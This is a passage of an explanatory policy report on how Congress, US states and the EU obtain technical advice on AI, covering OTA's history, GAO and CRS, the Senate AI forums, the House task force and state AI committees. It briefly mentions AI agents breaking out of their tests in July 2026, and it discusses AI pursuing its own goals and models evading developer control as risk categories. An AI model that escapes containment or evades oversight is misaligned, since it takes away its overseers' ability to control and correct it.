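The report then offered Congress several options. Congress could do nothing and leave the matter to judges and agencies. It could extend the wiretap law to new technologies and give e-mail the same protection as first-class post. It could put new controls on government databases, for example by creating a data protection board, or it could widen the law on computer crime. OTA did not choose among them, but it warned that doing nothing would prolong the confusion and ignore judges who had asked for guidance.

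Legislators had begun working on the law before OTA reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces it to a letter that Senator Patrick Leahy sent to the Attorney General in 1984. Leahy and a colleague introduced a bill in September 1985, a month before OTA's report, and the chair of the House subcommittee that had requested the study introduced an identical bill the same day. An OTA programme manager testified at a hearing on the proposal, according to the witness list (U.S. Congress, 1985). The Senate committee later quoted OTA's finding that legal protections for e-mail were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent".

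The sponsors rewrote the bill after objections from the Justice Department and from radio hobbyists, who feared that tuning past someone's phone call could be a crime. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the Senate passed it on October 1, 1986, and the House passed it the next day. The law protected e-mail in transit and in storage, but it did not create a data protection board. It also lengthened the list of crimes for which investigators could seek a wiretap, which helped win the Justice Department's support.

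OTA did not start this law, and Congress might have passed it without the study, but the study gave the committee an account of the technology and the gaps in existing law written by neither the Justice Department nor the companies selling e-mail. OTA played a more direct part in the Clean Air Act debates. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, OTA staff used models to show committees in both chambers what different provisions would do.

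The same institute cites research in which bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee. This doesn't show that expertise gets bills passed, since experienced sponsors with more staff may be better at both citing research and moving bills.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government, and the new majority stopped funding OTA the following year. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' questions.

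What happened after OTA closed supports Inouye. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the National Academies more often at first, but soon returned to its earlier level. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, seven years after the closure, and had completed only 16 by April 2020. If other agencies had been duplicating OTA's work, there should have been no such gap.

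Closing the office saved little money by federal standards. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut its budget to $15 million and moved most of its analysts into the research service. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, supported the compromise because he thought objective advice could save "millions and billions", but it did not become law.

Between 2005 and 2011, the government spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras along the border that never worked properly. The Brennan Center for Justice blames Congress for relying on assurances from Boeing, the contractor, that the technology was proven. Nobody can know whether OTA, had it still existed, would have caught the problem, or whether Congress would have listened.

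The complaint that OTA was too slow was stronger. Full reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House Science Committee, said too many of them arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders answered that its staff also testified, gave briefings and took part in informal discussions while the studies were under way.

The office could also work faster when it had to. In February 1983 a House committee asked whether lie detectors worked, as the Reagan administration was preparing to use them on many more federal employees. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that November. It had found almost no research on using the machines to screen employees, and it showed why screening was risky with a calculation that a legislator could follow without scientific training. Suppose 1,000 employees are tested, one is leaking secrets, and the test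 is right 95% of the time. The test will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people.

The accusation of bias did the most damage. Republicans pointed to OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls overall, but accused one division of putting discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed study. They commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

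Both sides may have had a point. A judgement that a weapon will fail can be technically sound and still depend on what counts as failure. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center that choosing what to study and which effects to count always involves values, and that OTA's manner sometimes hid this. The evenly split board did not protect the office from the charge.

This history is a warning for anyone who wants an OTA for advanced AI. The e-mail study mostly described existing technology and law, which staff could check with a survey, while the missile study assessed a future system whose supporters and opponents divided largely by party. Whether developers will be able to control much more capable AI is closer to the question in the missile study, and an honest answer may well disappoint one of the parties.

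### What the remaining agencies can tell a member about AI

The Congressional Research Service can tell a member what the law is, what a proposal would change and what each side argues. Its list of AI publications, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has about 75 entries, on subjects from companion chatbots to the water data centres use. It also lists which analysts to call.

A good example is the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short paper published five weeks after President Trump signed the executive order it discusses, which is dated June 2, 2026. The order asks developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Service explains that the review could reveal dangerous abilities earlier, but that companies can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short. It also points out that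 a government store of sensitive details about the models would attract attackers, and that the order provides no new money. It then asks whether Congress should keep the voluntary approach or require testing.

An aide could use that paper to prepare for a hearing within an hour. But it doesn't estimate how likely the harms are or how much the review would reduce the risk, so the aide couldn't use it to determine whether mandatory testing would be worth its cost. The research service took a similar approach to the federal government's dispute with Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that the service's analysts gave Congress the options of more oversight, new legislation or waiting for the courts, and didn't endorse any of them.

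GAO comes closest to replacing OTA. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff, and by August 2023 the team had 157, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. That is more than OTA's cap of 143, but the GAO team also audits federal science programmes and advises on engineering projects. Unlike OTA, it has no board of legislators. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who once worked for the research service, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

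One of its recent products, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI. An analyst using it picks an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, then chooses indicators, analyses the data and draws up policy options. GAO sorted the relevant factors into science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. These categories help an analyst avoid overlooking a factor, but someone still has to do the analysis before a member can know whether the country is ahead. The focus on competitiveness also affects the conclusions, because such a study treats lost jobs and electricity use as side issues.

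GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, a study begun in May 2026, looks more like OTA's work. Its outline covers how AI has changed what attackers can do, how it helps defenders and what policies might help. GAO goes further in its audits by making recommendations. After examining federal purchases of AI, for example, it recommended that the Department of Veterans Affairs collect and share lessons from its contracts. GAO can check what an agency has done with AI much more easily than it can judge what a private developer's next model will do.

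The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost the government and forecasts the economy and the federal budget. Its early 2026 outlook counted generative AI among the things supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). AEI reports that the office assumed AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Fortune (2026) reports that this would make the economy 1% larger by 2036.

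That is about a fifteenth of the yearly boost that Goldman Sachs economists projected in 2023, though they may have measured productivity differently. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, but that nobody could know the real number. The office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* describes the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the budget as uncertain.

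Congress needs a single forecast to plan spending, but an aide should be careful about using it to judge an AI bill. An assumption of 0.1 points a year describes a future in which AI changes the economy slowly, not one in which it transforms the economy or causes a disaster. A budget estimate for an audit law would also mainly cover what the government spends or collects. It would mostly omit the delay to new models and the disasters avoided, which decided the result in the worked example.

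### Germany and Britain

Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, a technology assessment office that serves the Bundestag, its parliament. Transformer credits this with making Germany one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The example weakens the argument that technology assessment is too slow for AI. A standing office already has staff and a way to take requests, so it can start work without waiting for legislators to set up a committee. But a study published then could cover only the chatbots of early 2023, so members voting on AI agents in 2026 would need a new one.

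Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mostly works on a smaller scale. It consults outside experts and writes short briefings, many only four pages long, for MPs and members of the House of Lords. A four-page briefing suits a member with ten minutes before a debate, but it has little room for the kind of modelling OTA did on air pollution.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than normal civil service rates, has the country's deepest technical knowledge of frontier AI. This gives ministers better advice, but Parliament must still rely on the executive for technical judgements, as Congress did before 1972.

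### Fellows, boot camps and lobbyists

Private organisations provide much of the technical help that Congress doesn't pay for. The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career congressional and administration staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also helps run a network for more senior officials, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

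Other groups hold briefings. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu together with experts from think tanks, industry and national security organisations. They discussed what might signal that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, and which precautions the government would not regret taking.

Such meetings can be useful, but legislators often choose sources that share their politics. Foster and Lieu are Democrats, and the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship is for conservatives. Democratic and Republican aides may both be well informed and still arrive at a hearing with different facts. When OTA existed, both parties oversaw it and received the same reports.

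Companies have far more people to send to Congress. Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (American Prospect, 2026) cites a count in which six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists. That is more than twice the size of GAO's technology team in 2023. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, a little more than OTA's last budget in today's money.

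Lobbyists can be very good at explaining technology. Many have worked in Congress and know what an aide needs, and the companies they represent employ people who understand AI systems better than anyone in government. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but also earns money from selling chips. An aide can learn from Nvidia how a chip works, but should get a second opinion on whether the government should restrict its export.

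Critics say that privately funded fellows also have too many links to the technology industry. Even if fellows take no instructions, whoever pays for the programme can influence which people and views it selects and which subjects get free staff. An office that can't afford experts on both AI safety and AI in hiring may work on whichever one a donor funds.

Kosar sees privately funded fellowships as broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. Without a funded fellow, many offices would realistically have nobody with technical training. But he also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" that it could hire itself. Hiring its own experts would answer the critics better than banning fellowships, because a ban would remove the experts but not the lobbyists.

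In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced that he would hire a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no other House member appeared to have directly recruited someone to work only on AI.

Members usually get technical knowledge through briefings from committee staff, but Moran does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so when control of the House changes, the new majority can choose most of the few AI experts there. A fellow in Moran's own office would not depend on Moran's committee seats or on which party controls the House. But one aide can't replace a panel of 20 people with opposing interests, and the office may lose the fellow's knowledge when the fellow leaves.

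### Chatbots as aides

Many aides now also ask AI systems for help. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published in August 2026, is based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. A Republican aide said he used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. His subcommittee had also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. State Senator Amber Hulse of South Dakota, where senators have no full-time staff, uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

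Both chambers of Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, about half of which are in use. Its rules bar staff from entering constituents' personal information or letting a chatbot finalise legislation. Most of the staffers interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them. That summer, one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's aides pasted a chatbot's answer, including its timestamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill.

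For an aide who covers six subjects and has no technical training, a chatbot may be the best tutor available. It can explain a term at any hour or find the section of a long bill that defines a frontier developer. Staff told the Post that the tools sometimes cite bills that don't exist, but an aide can catch that mistake by looking up the bill number. It is much harder to notice that a list of witnesses leaves out a school of thought, or that a set of questions misses the weak point in a company's safety plan.

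Using chatbots for advice on AI also raises a conflict of interest, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft make the chatbots and Congress is deciding how to regulate them. Nobody has shown that the products give slanted advice on AI bills, but congressional offices have no routine way to find out. Staff can guard against slanted advice by putting the same question to chatbots from competing companies and then calling an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than most. Her staff must take AI training, may not use AI to produce final speeches, and face unannounced checks.

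### Proposals to rebuild OTA

The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left the money out. Max Moran renewed the call to reopen OTA in September 2026, arguing that Congress has very few trustworthy sources on technology.

Support extends beyond the left. Kosar and Zach Graves, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued for a new version of OTA in 2018. But the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* records lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about its effectiveness and political baggage. Congress also asked the National Academy of Public Administration to review its scientific advice. The academy's 2019 report did not evaluate a revival of OTA because legislators had spent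 two decades building up GAO instead. It recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and adding a small office to help committees recruit scientific advisers.

Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost nearly $100 million a year. At that price, it would pay for itself if it saved Congress from one mistake as expensive as the virtual border fence every ten years. It would be cheaper to expand GAO's team, which has survived several changes of party control. The Brennan Center for Justice proposes adding a hub there to connect members with outside experts and screen those experts for conflicts of interest.

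A new office would also have to take requests differently than OTA did. Graves notes that committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s, so an office that worked mainly for committee chairs would miss much of what Congress does. Letting all 535 members make requests would widen the office's support but could overwhelm a small staff with minor questions.

Pay would be another problem, because Congress can't match AI companies' salaries. Kosar doesn't expect such offices to attract the leading experts, but he thinks they could still hire people who know much more than the average legislator, enough to spot many of the weak points in a company's briefing. The larger obstacle, in his view, is that voters already think Congress has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

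## Study committees on AI in Congress and the states

Both chambers of Congress and most states have set up temporary groups to study AI, though Congress has not reopened its technology assessment office. These study committees may consist of legislators, officials, outside experts or a mixture. They need few permanent staff, which avoids the political objection that Kosar described. But once a committee disbands, nobody has the job of updating its advice.

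### Nine closed forums in the Senate

In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. With Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) listed the attendees and interviewed many of the guests.

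Wagstaff (2025), in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, compared hearings with forums after a fellowship in Senator Mark Kelly's office. A hearing has about three witnesses, who answer senators' questions. A forum brought together 15 to 22 experts from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups, and only senators and their staff could watch. The hosts moderated and wanted the experts to challenge one another. VentureBeat reported that Schumer planned for the other senators to "just listen".

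More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where they could not ask questions. About 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Later forums had a broader mix of guests, and five of the 15 at the forum on jobs came from unions. But far fewer senators attended these later forums. Only two besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risks. Most senators who attended any forum therefore saw the one with the most famous executives.

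Their staff may have learned more. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke at the seventh forum, said in *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) that about 80 congressional staffers were there taking notes. He also found the senators well informed and thought closing the sessions helped because nobody was performing for television. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Both views have merit. The hosts later published the experts' written statements, but the public cannot read the experts' replies to one another, which were the forums' main advantage over hearings.

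The choice of guests also affected which questions came up. At the forum on national security, three of the 21 guests came from civil society groups or unions, and most of the other 18 came from the technology and defence industries. According to Miller, those 18 spent little time on whether the government should buy more military AI or what the dangers would be. Matthew Biggs, the one union leader present, objected to "big bets" of public money on technology that nobody was sure about.

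Guests also had little time to speak. The forum on high-impact uses of AI gave 16 guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each, and divided the session between risks and opportunities. Bank representatives described what AI had done for their industry. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about unfair lending algorithms but did not get another turn.

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end in disaster or turn out well. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave a p(doom) in double digits. Several guests said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had called for a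 pause in AI development that spring, told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology think tank, declined to give a number and compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. A legislator who accepts this still needs probabilities, but separate ones for each policy. In the audit example, the legislator needed to know how much an audit would reduce the risk, which nobody can answer in 30 seconds. The forum's second hour was on solutions. Russell complained afterwards that many guests had denied the risk but none had claimed to know how to control such a system.

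### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The introduction to this 31-page roadmap lists both benefits (advances in science, medicine and agriculture, and gains in productivity) and risks (disruption to jobs, legal uncertainty, changes in national security and "potential doomsday scenarios"), but doesn't estimate the size of any of them.

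The recommendations are less evenly balanced. The first chapter, on innovation, sets a target of at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. The senators took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier study group. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also spoke at two of the forums. The chapter on risks has no target or deadline. In it, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fall short of industry standards, and encouraged Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release.

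After nine forums, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also left the hardest estimate to the committees. It encouraged them to define AGI, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy based on the answers. These steps are sensible and close to those in the worked example. But 17 specialists had just disagreed about the estimate in front of committee staff, who had no obvious way to make it themselves.

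IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit safeguards in the roadmap. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had attended the first forum, complained in The Hill that the roadmap's focus on innovation "overshadows the real-world harms" of AI. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, who also attended that forum, praised the roadmap as a guide to more consistent regulation, according to Lawfare.

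One defence of the roadmap is that the senators included only what all four could support. Both parties can usually agree to fund research, while a binding rule draws opposition as soon as someone drafts it. But a reader who doesn't know how the senators chose their recommendations could mistake their points of agreement for a judgement that the benefits outweigh the harms.

### The House task force

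The House assigned 24 members to its study rather than four. Its Republican speaker and Democratic leader launched the task force in February 2024 with 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Republican Jay Obernolte chaired it, and Democrat Ted Lieu was co-chair. The members met with more than 100 experts, according to Claims Journal (2024).

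The House's bipartisan task force on AI published a 253-page report on December 17, 2024. The law firm Steptoe counts 66 findings and 85 recommendations, though others count 89 recommendations. NOTUS, a Washington news site, quotes Representative Don Beyer, a Democratic member, as saying that all 24 members put their names to the proposals.

The task force began with general principles. The first was to identify whether an AI issue is new, which resembles setting the baseline in the audit example. Two others were to promote innovation and to protect people against AI's risks and harms. Few in Congress would oppose either goal, but members need help when a bill would advance one at the expense of the other.

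The task force preferred separate rules for each industry, added gradually. This makes some benefits and harms easier to compare. For example, a health committee can weigh the cancers that screening software finds against its errors without settling what AI will do to the economy. The approach works less well for a frontier model that people use in every industry, or for a risk that arises before anyone has sold the model.

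Fox News reported similar reactions. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist, called the report thoughtful but wanted clearer priorities among its many recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, a research group, objected that the report put too little emphasis on catastrophic risks and gave too little detail about timing. JD Harriman, a patent lawyer, welcomed the gradual approach, saying that early regulation had held back other technologies before people understood them.

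The timing was also poor. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans were weeks away from controlling both chambers and the White House. The members had written their plan by consensus, but Republicans would soon no longer need Democratic support for much of their agenda.

### What became law

Schumer said the next step would "be done by the committees" of the Senate, according to FedScoop, and he hoped to pass bipartisan bills before the end of 2024.

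Wagstaff lists the AI provisions that became law in that Congress, including a trial of AI for refuelling military aircraft in flight, rewards for people who find flaws in the Defense Department's AI systems, AI training tools for air traffic controllers, and a study of AI methods for overseeing nuclear reactors. All are small parts of larger laws on defence, aviation and fire safety. In autumn 2023, months before they published the roadmap, the forum hosts had already proposed a reward programme for finding flaws, so it is hard to credit the roadmap with that idea.

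In 2025 the next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans posting intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had supported considering such a law. But the harm was easy to understand and had identifiable victims, and the House vote was 409 to 2, so Congress might well have acted without any study.

A large budget law passed the same year gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models and the military about $1.4 billion for AI. The $150 million is less than half a percent of the senators' yearly target for non-defence spending, although existing programmes also counted towards that target. So the parts of the roadmap that industry liked best have not done especially well either. Nothing on Wagstaff's list, which ends in July 2025, requires frontier model developers to test their models or report accidents.

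Wagstaff also worked on a bill that matched one of the roadmap's more modest ideas, a public campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Kelly, a Democrat, needed a Republican partner. Some offices turned the idea down, one was busy with another AI topic, and one asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Rounds eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill in July 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress. A combined version followed in May 2025 with four sponsors, two of whom had hosted the forums. It included no national strategy or funding, and two months later the Commerce Committee had still not acted on it.

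If a free education campaign with sponsors from both parties can stall, a lack of information about AI's benefits and harms is not the main problem. Study committees can suggest bills and connect possible partners, but they don't control the committee calendar or the budget.

### Benefits and harms in open hearings

Unlike the closed forums, public hearings left a public record of how senators responded to experts' claims. Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The hearings covered general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former company insiders.

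Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then used thematic analysis, grouping similar statements to find recurring ideas. Leach identified three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

The paper counts ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, as industry representatives. But it also says that 21 people testified, and its appendix lists 21. The appendix classifies eight of them as technology industry only and three as both industry and research, which puts the industry share between 38% and 52%. Two of those three are Yoshua Bengio, who has called for a pause in AI development, and Gary Marcus, a retired professor, so treating all eleven as speaking for AI companies would be misleading. Industry was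 the largest group at these hearings but may not have been a majority.

Leach's main finding is that senators largely accepted unspecific claims of benefit and sometimes dropped the witnesses' own qualifications. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, and added that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer", screening X-rays and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". A conjecture had begun to sound like a measured effect. (The X-ray example has since gained good evidence from the Swedish breast-screening trial.)

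The witnesses who warned about AI also claimed large benefits for it. Russell valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculated to be about 222 times the value of the US stock market. Senators would need to know how Russell arrived at that figure to make much use of it.

Leach concludes that this way of talking about benefits made AI's harms seem worth accepting. The quotations support the narrower claim that senators rarely asked for evidence of benefits, but they don't show that benefits dominated the hearings. Blumenthal introduced the list of productive uses by saying "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that this hearing had mostly been about harms. Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often senators challenged a claim, or check whether they accepted vague claims of harm just as readily.

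There is stronger evidence that legislators treated AI development as inevitable. Blumenthal told a hearing that a pause was not going to happen because companies were in a "gold rush", and Senator Cory Booker said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. They may have been right that a pause was politically impossible. But when a legislator treats a policy as impossible, nobody works out its benefits and harms or compares it with the alternatives.

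### What 18 state committees wrote about

State committees have documented their work better. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched every state's legislature and executive branch for AI committees. It found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published at least one report. The reports are between 5 and 100 pages long.

To compare them, the researchers sorted the reports' examples into nine areas, including government services, health, education and agriculture. In each area they gave every report one score for benefits and another for risks:

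- 0 if the report did not mention them;
- 1 if it mentioned them only in passing;
- 2 if it discussed them in substance, for example in a section of their own or with several examples.

The highest possible total for 18 reports is 36. For government services, the reports scored 30 on benefits (83% of the maximum) and 21 on risks (58%). For health, they scored 23 on benefits and 17 on risks, which the paper gives as 63% and 47%. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

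These percentages don't show what share of states discussed a topic, because different mixes of reports can produce the same score. A risk score of 21 could mean that all 18 reports mentioned risks and three discussed them in depth, or that ten discussed them in depth, one mentioned them and seven left them out. Across all areas, benefits scored higher than risks by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers allowed for scores from the same state or area tending to be similar.

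The scores measure how much attention a report gave to each side, and a committee can list many uses of AI while recommending strict rules for them. Texas's council, for example, proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business. The scores also don't show what the right balance would have been. If AI's benefits to farming are larger than its risks, a fair report would give the benefits more space, although it is hard to believe that there are no risks.

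The researchers then compared the risks in the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. This time they counted any mention of a risk, however brief.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI works worse for some groups than others | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
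| More inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but 16% fits better because three of 18 reports is 16.7%, and no whole number of reports comes to 13%. The committees raised AI pursuing its own goals far less often than the research sources did. At the research sources' rate, eight or nine of the reports would have mentioned it.

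Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. Migineishvili and colleagues chose the repository because its sources sort AI risks into categories, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven. A paper written to catalogue risks will include more of them than a report on how a state should use AI. But that cannot explain the whole gap, because the state reports mentioned unequal performance and lack of transparency more often than the research did.

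The committees' assignments probably explain more. Ten of the 18 reports cite better government operations as a reason for the work. Oklahoma's report is a strategy for state agencies, Wisconsin's is about the workforce, and South Dakota's committee also studied children's access to the internet. An agency that buys software to process benefit claims should worry about whether the software treats some applicants unfairly, but it has less reason to study whether a future model might escape its developer's control.

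The reports, which date from 2020 to 2025, are also old for this subject. Vermont's came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and all of them predate the July 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests. A committee starting work now would probably cover that risk.

A legislator should therefore be careful about citing these reports as evidence about frontier AI. The Illinois task force's 2024 report, for example, did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals, and neither did the other 17. Two years later, the state's audit law defined catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. Legislators who wanted a study of that danger had to look elsewhere, for example to the expert group that California later set up specifically for frontier models.

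### Who advised the states, and with what result

Outside advice to the state committees often came from industry. New Jersey named 35 outside participants, including 19 from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Like the lobbyists in Congress, these companies know their products well, but they have more reason to describe a chatbot's successes than the times it misinformed people.

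Many of the recommendations were vague. Georgia's committee urged continued efforts to "monitor and update state law" without specifying which laws or how, and Connecticut's proposed a permanent advisory committee. More study can be worthwhile, as the valley example showed, but only if someone decides what to find out and how the answer would change what the state does. New Jersey's group argued against waiting to adopt generative AI because catching up later would be harder. That is a real disadvantage of delay in learning to use the tools, but it has little bearing on how to regulate the companies that make them.

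The committees may still have influenced legislation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and others that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. But a legislature already worried about AI is more likely both to form a committee and to pass such laws, so the committees may not have caused the laws.

### How Congress divided by party

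At the end of 2023 Senator Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government at the forums. Schumer reported that every guest at the first forum raised a hand when asked whether the government should regulate AI. But the question did not specify what the rules would be, who would have to follow them or what they would cost. Some of the agreement may have lasted only because nobody had to vote on a bill.

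In June 2026, NOTUS published a database of congressional views on AI. A journalist there collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible and found enough to classify 256 of them, a little under half of Congress. Members who had sponsored safeguards or made sceptical remarks usually went into a "critical" group, and members who wanted deregulation to advance AI went into a "positive" group. The rest were "mixed". The journalist then emailed every member to check the result. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and some classifications changed.

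Nearly 70% of the Republicans in the database were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said the parties differed over how permissive regulation should be, and several other Republicans stressed competition with China. Democrats were more likely to mention lost jobs, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

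The "critical" label upset some of the Democrats who received it. Their press staff called and wrote to say that the member had a more nuanced view and also supported innovation. Representative Dave Min of California had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. After the email, Min sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and moved to the mixed group. The first version of the database had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, which would have put the critical share of Democrats close to 70%, about the same as the positive share of Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a different category, from mixed to very positive.

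Members may have objected because the label was wrong, or because they did not want to look hostile to an industry that was spending heavily on the coming election. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that this money affects members of Congress. The journalist also counted support for safeguards as criticism of the technology, which made a misleading label likely. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases, and wants audits so that people live to benefit, could be grouped with someone who expects nothing good from it.

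The database also covers only members who had said or done enough to be classified, and members with strong views are more likely to have spoken. Nobody made a similar count in 2023, so the evidence that the parties have moved apart comes from members' memories. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress that year, said "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt" and partly blamed President Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

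Because of the split, it is more useful for an aide to ask about a particular measure than about AI in general. The House vote on intimate images was nearly unanimous even though the parties disagreed about the technology. Agreement on frontier AI is harder to reach. Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan draft bill combined safety rules with limits on state regulation, and NOTUS expected a bill of that kind to have trouble winning votes in both parties.

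## The dispute over what the EU AI Act would cost

Legislators in the European Union usually get more figures than the Senate roadmap offered. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, usually publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal. Its staff describe the problem, compare possible solutions, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal and vote on it.

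The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and puts duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, for example software that grades students or screens job applicants. Most of the dispute over cost has been about these high-risk rules.

### What the Commission priced

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares five options:

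- a voluntary label for AI systems;
- separate rules for particular sectors or uses;
- binding rules for high-risk AI in every sector;
- the same binding rules, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI;
- binding rules for all AI.

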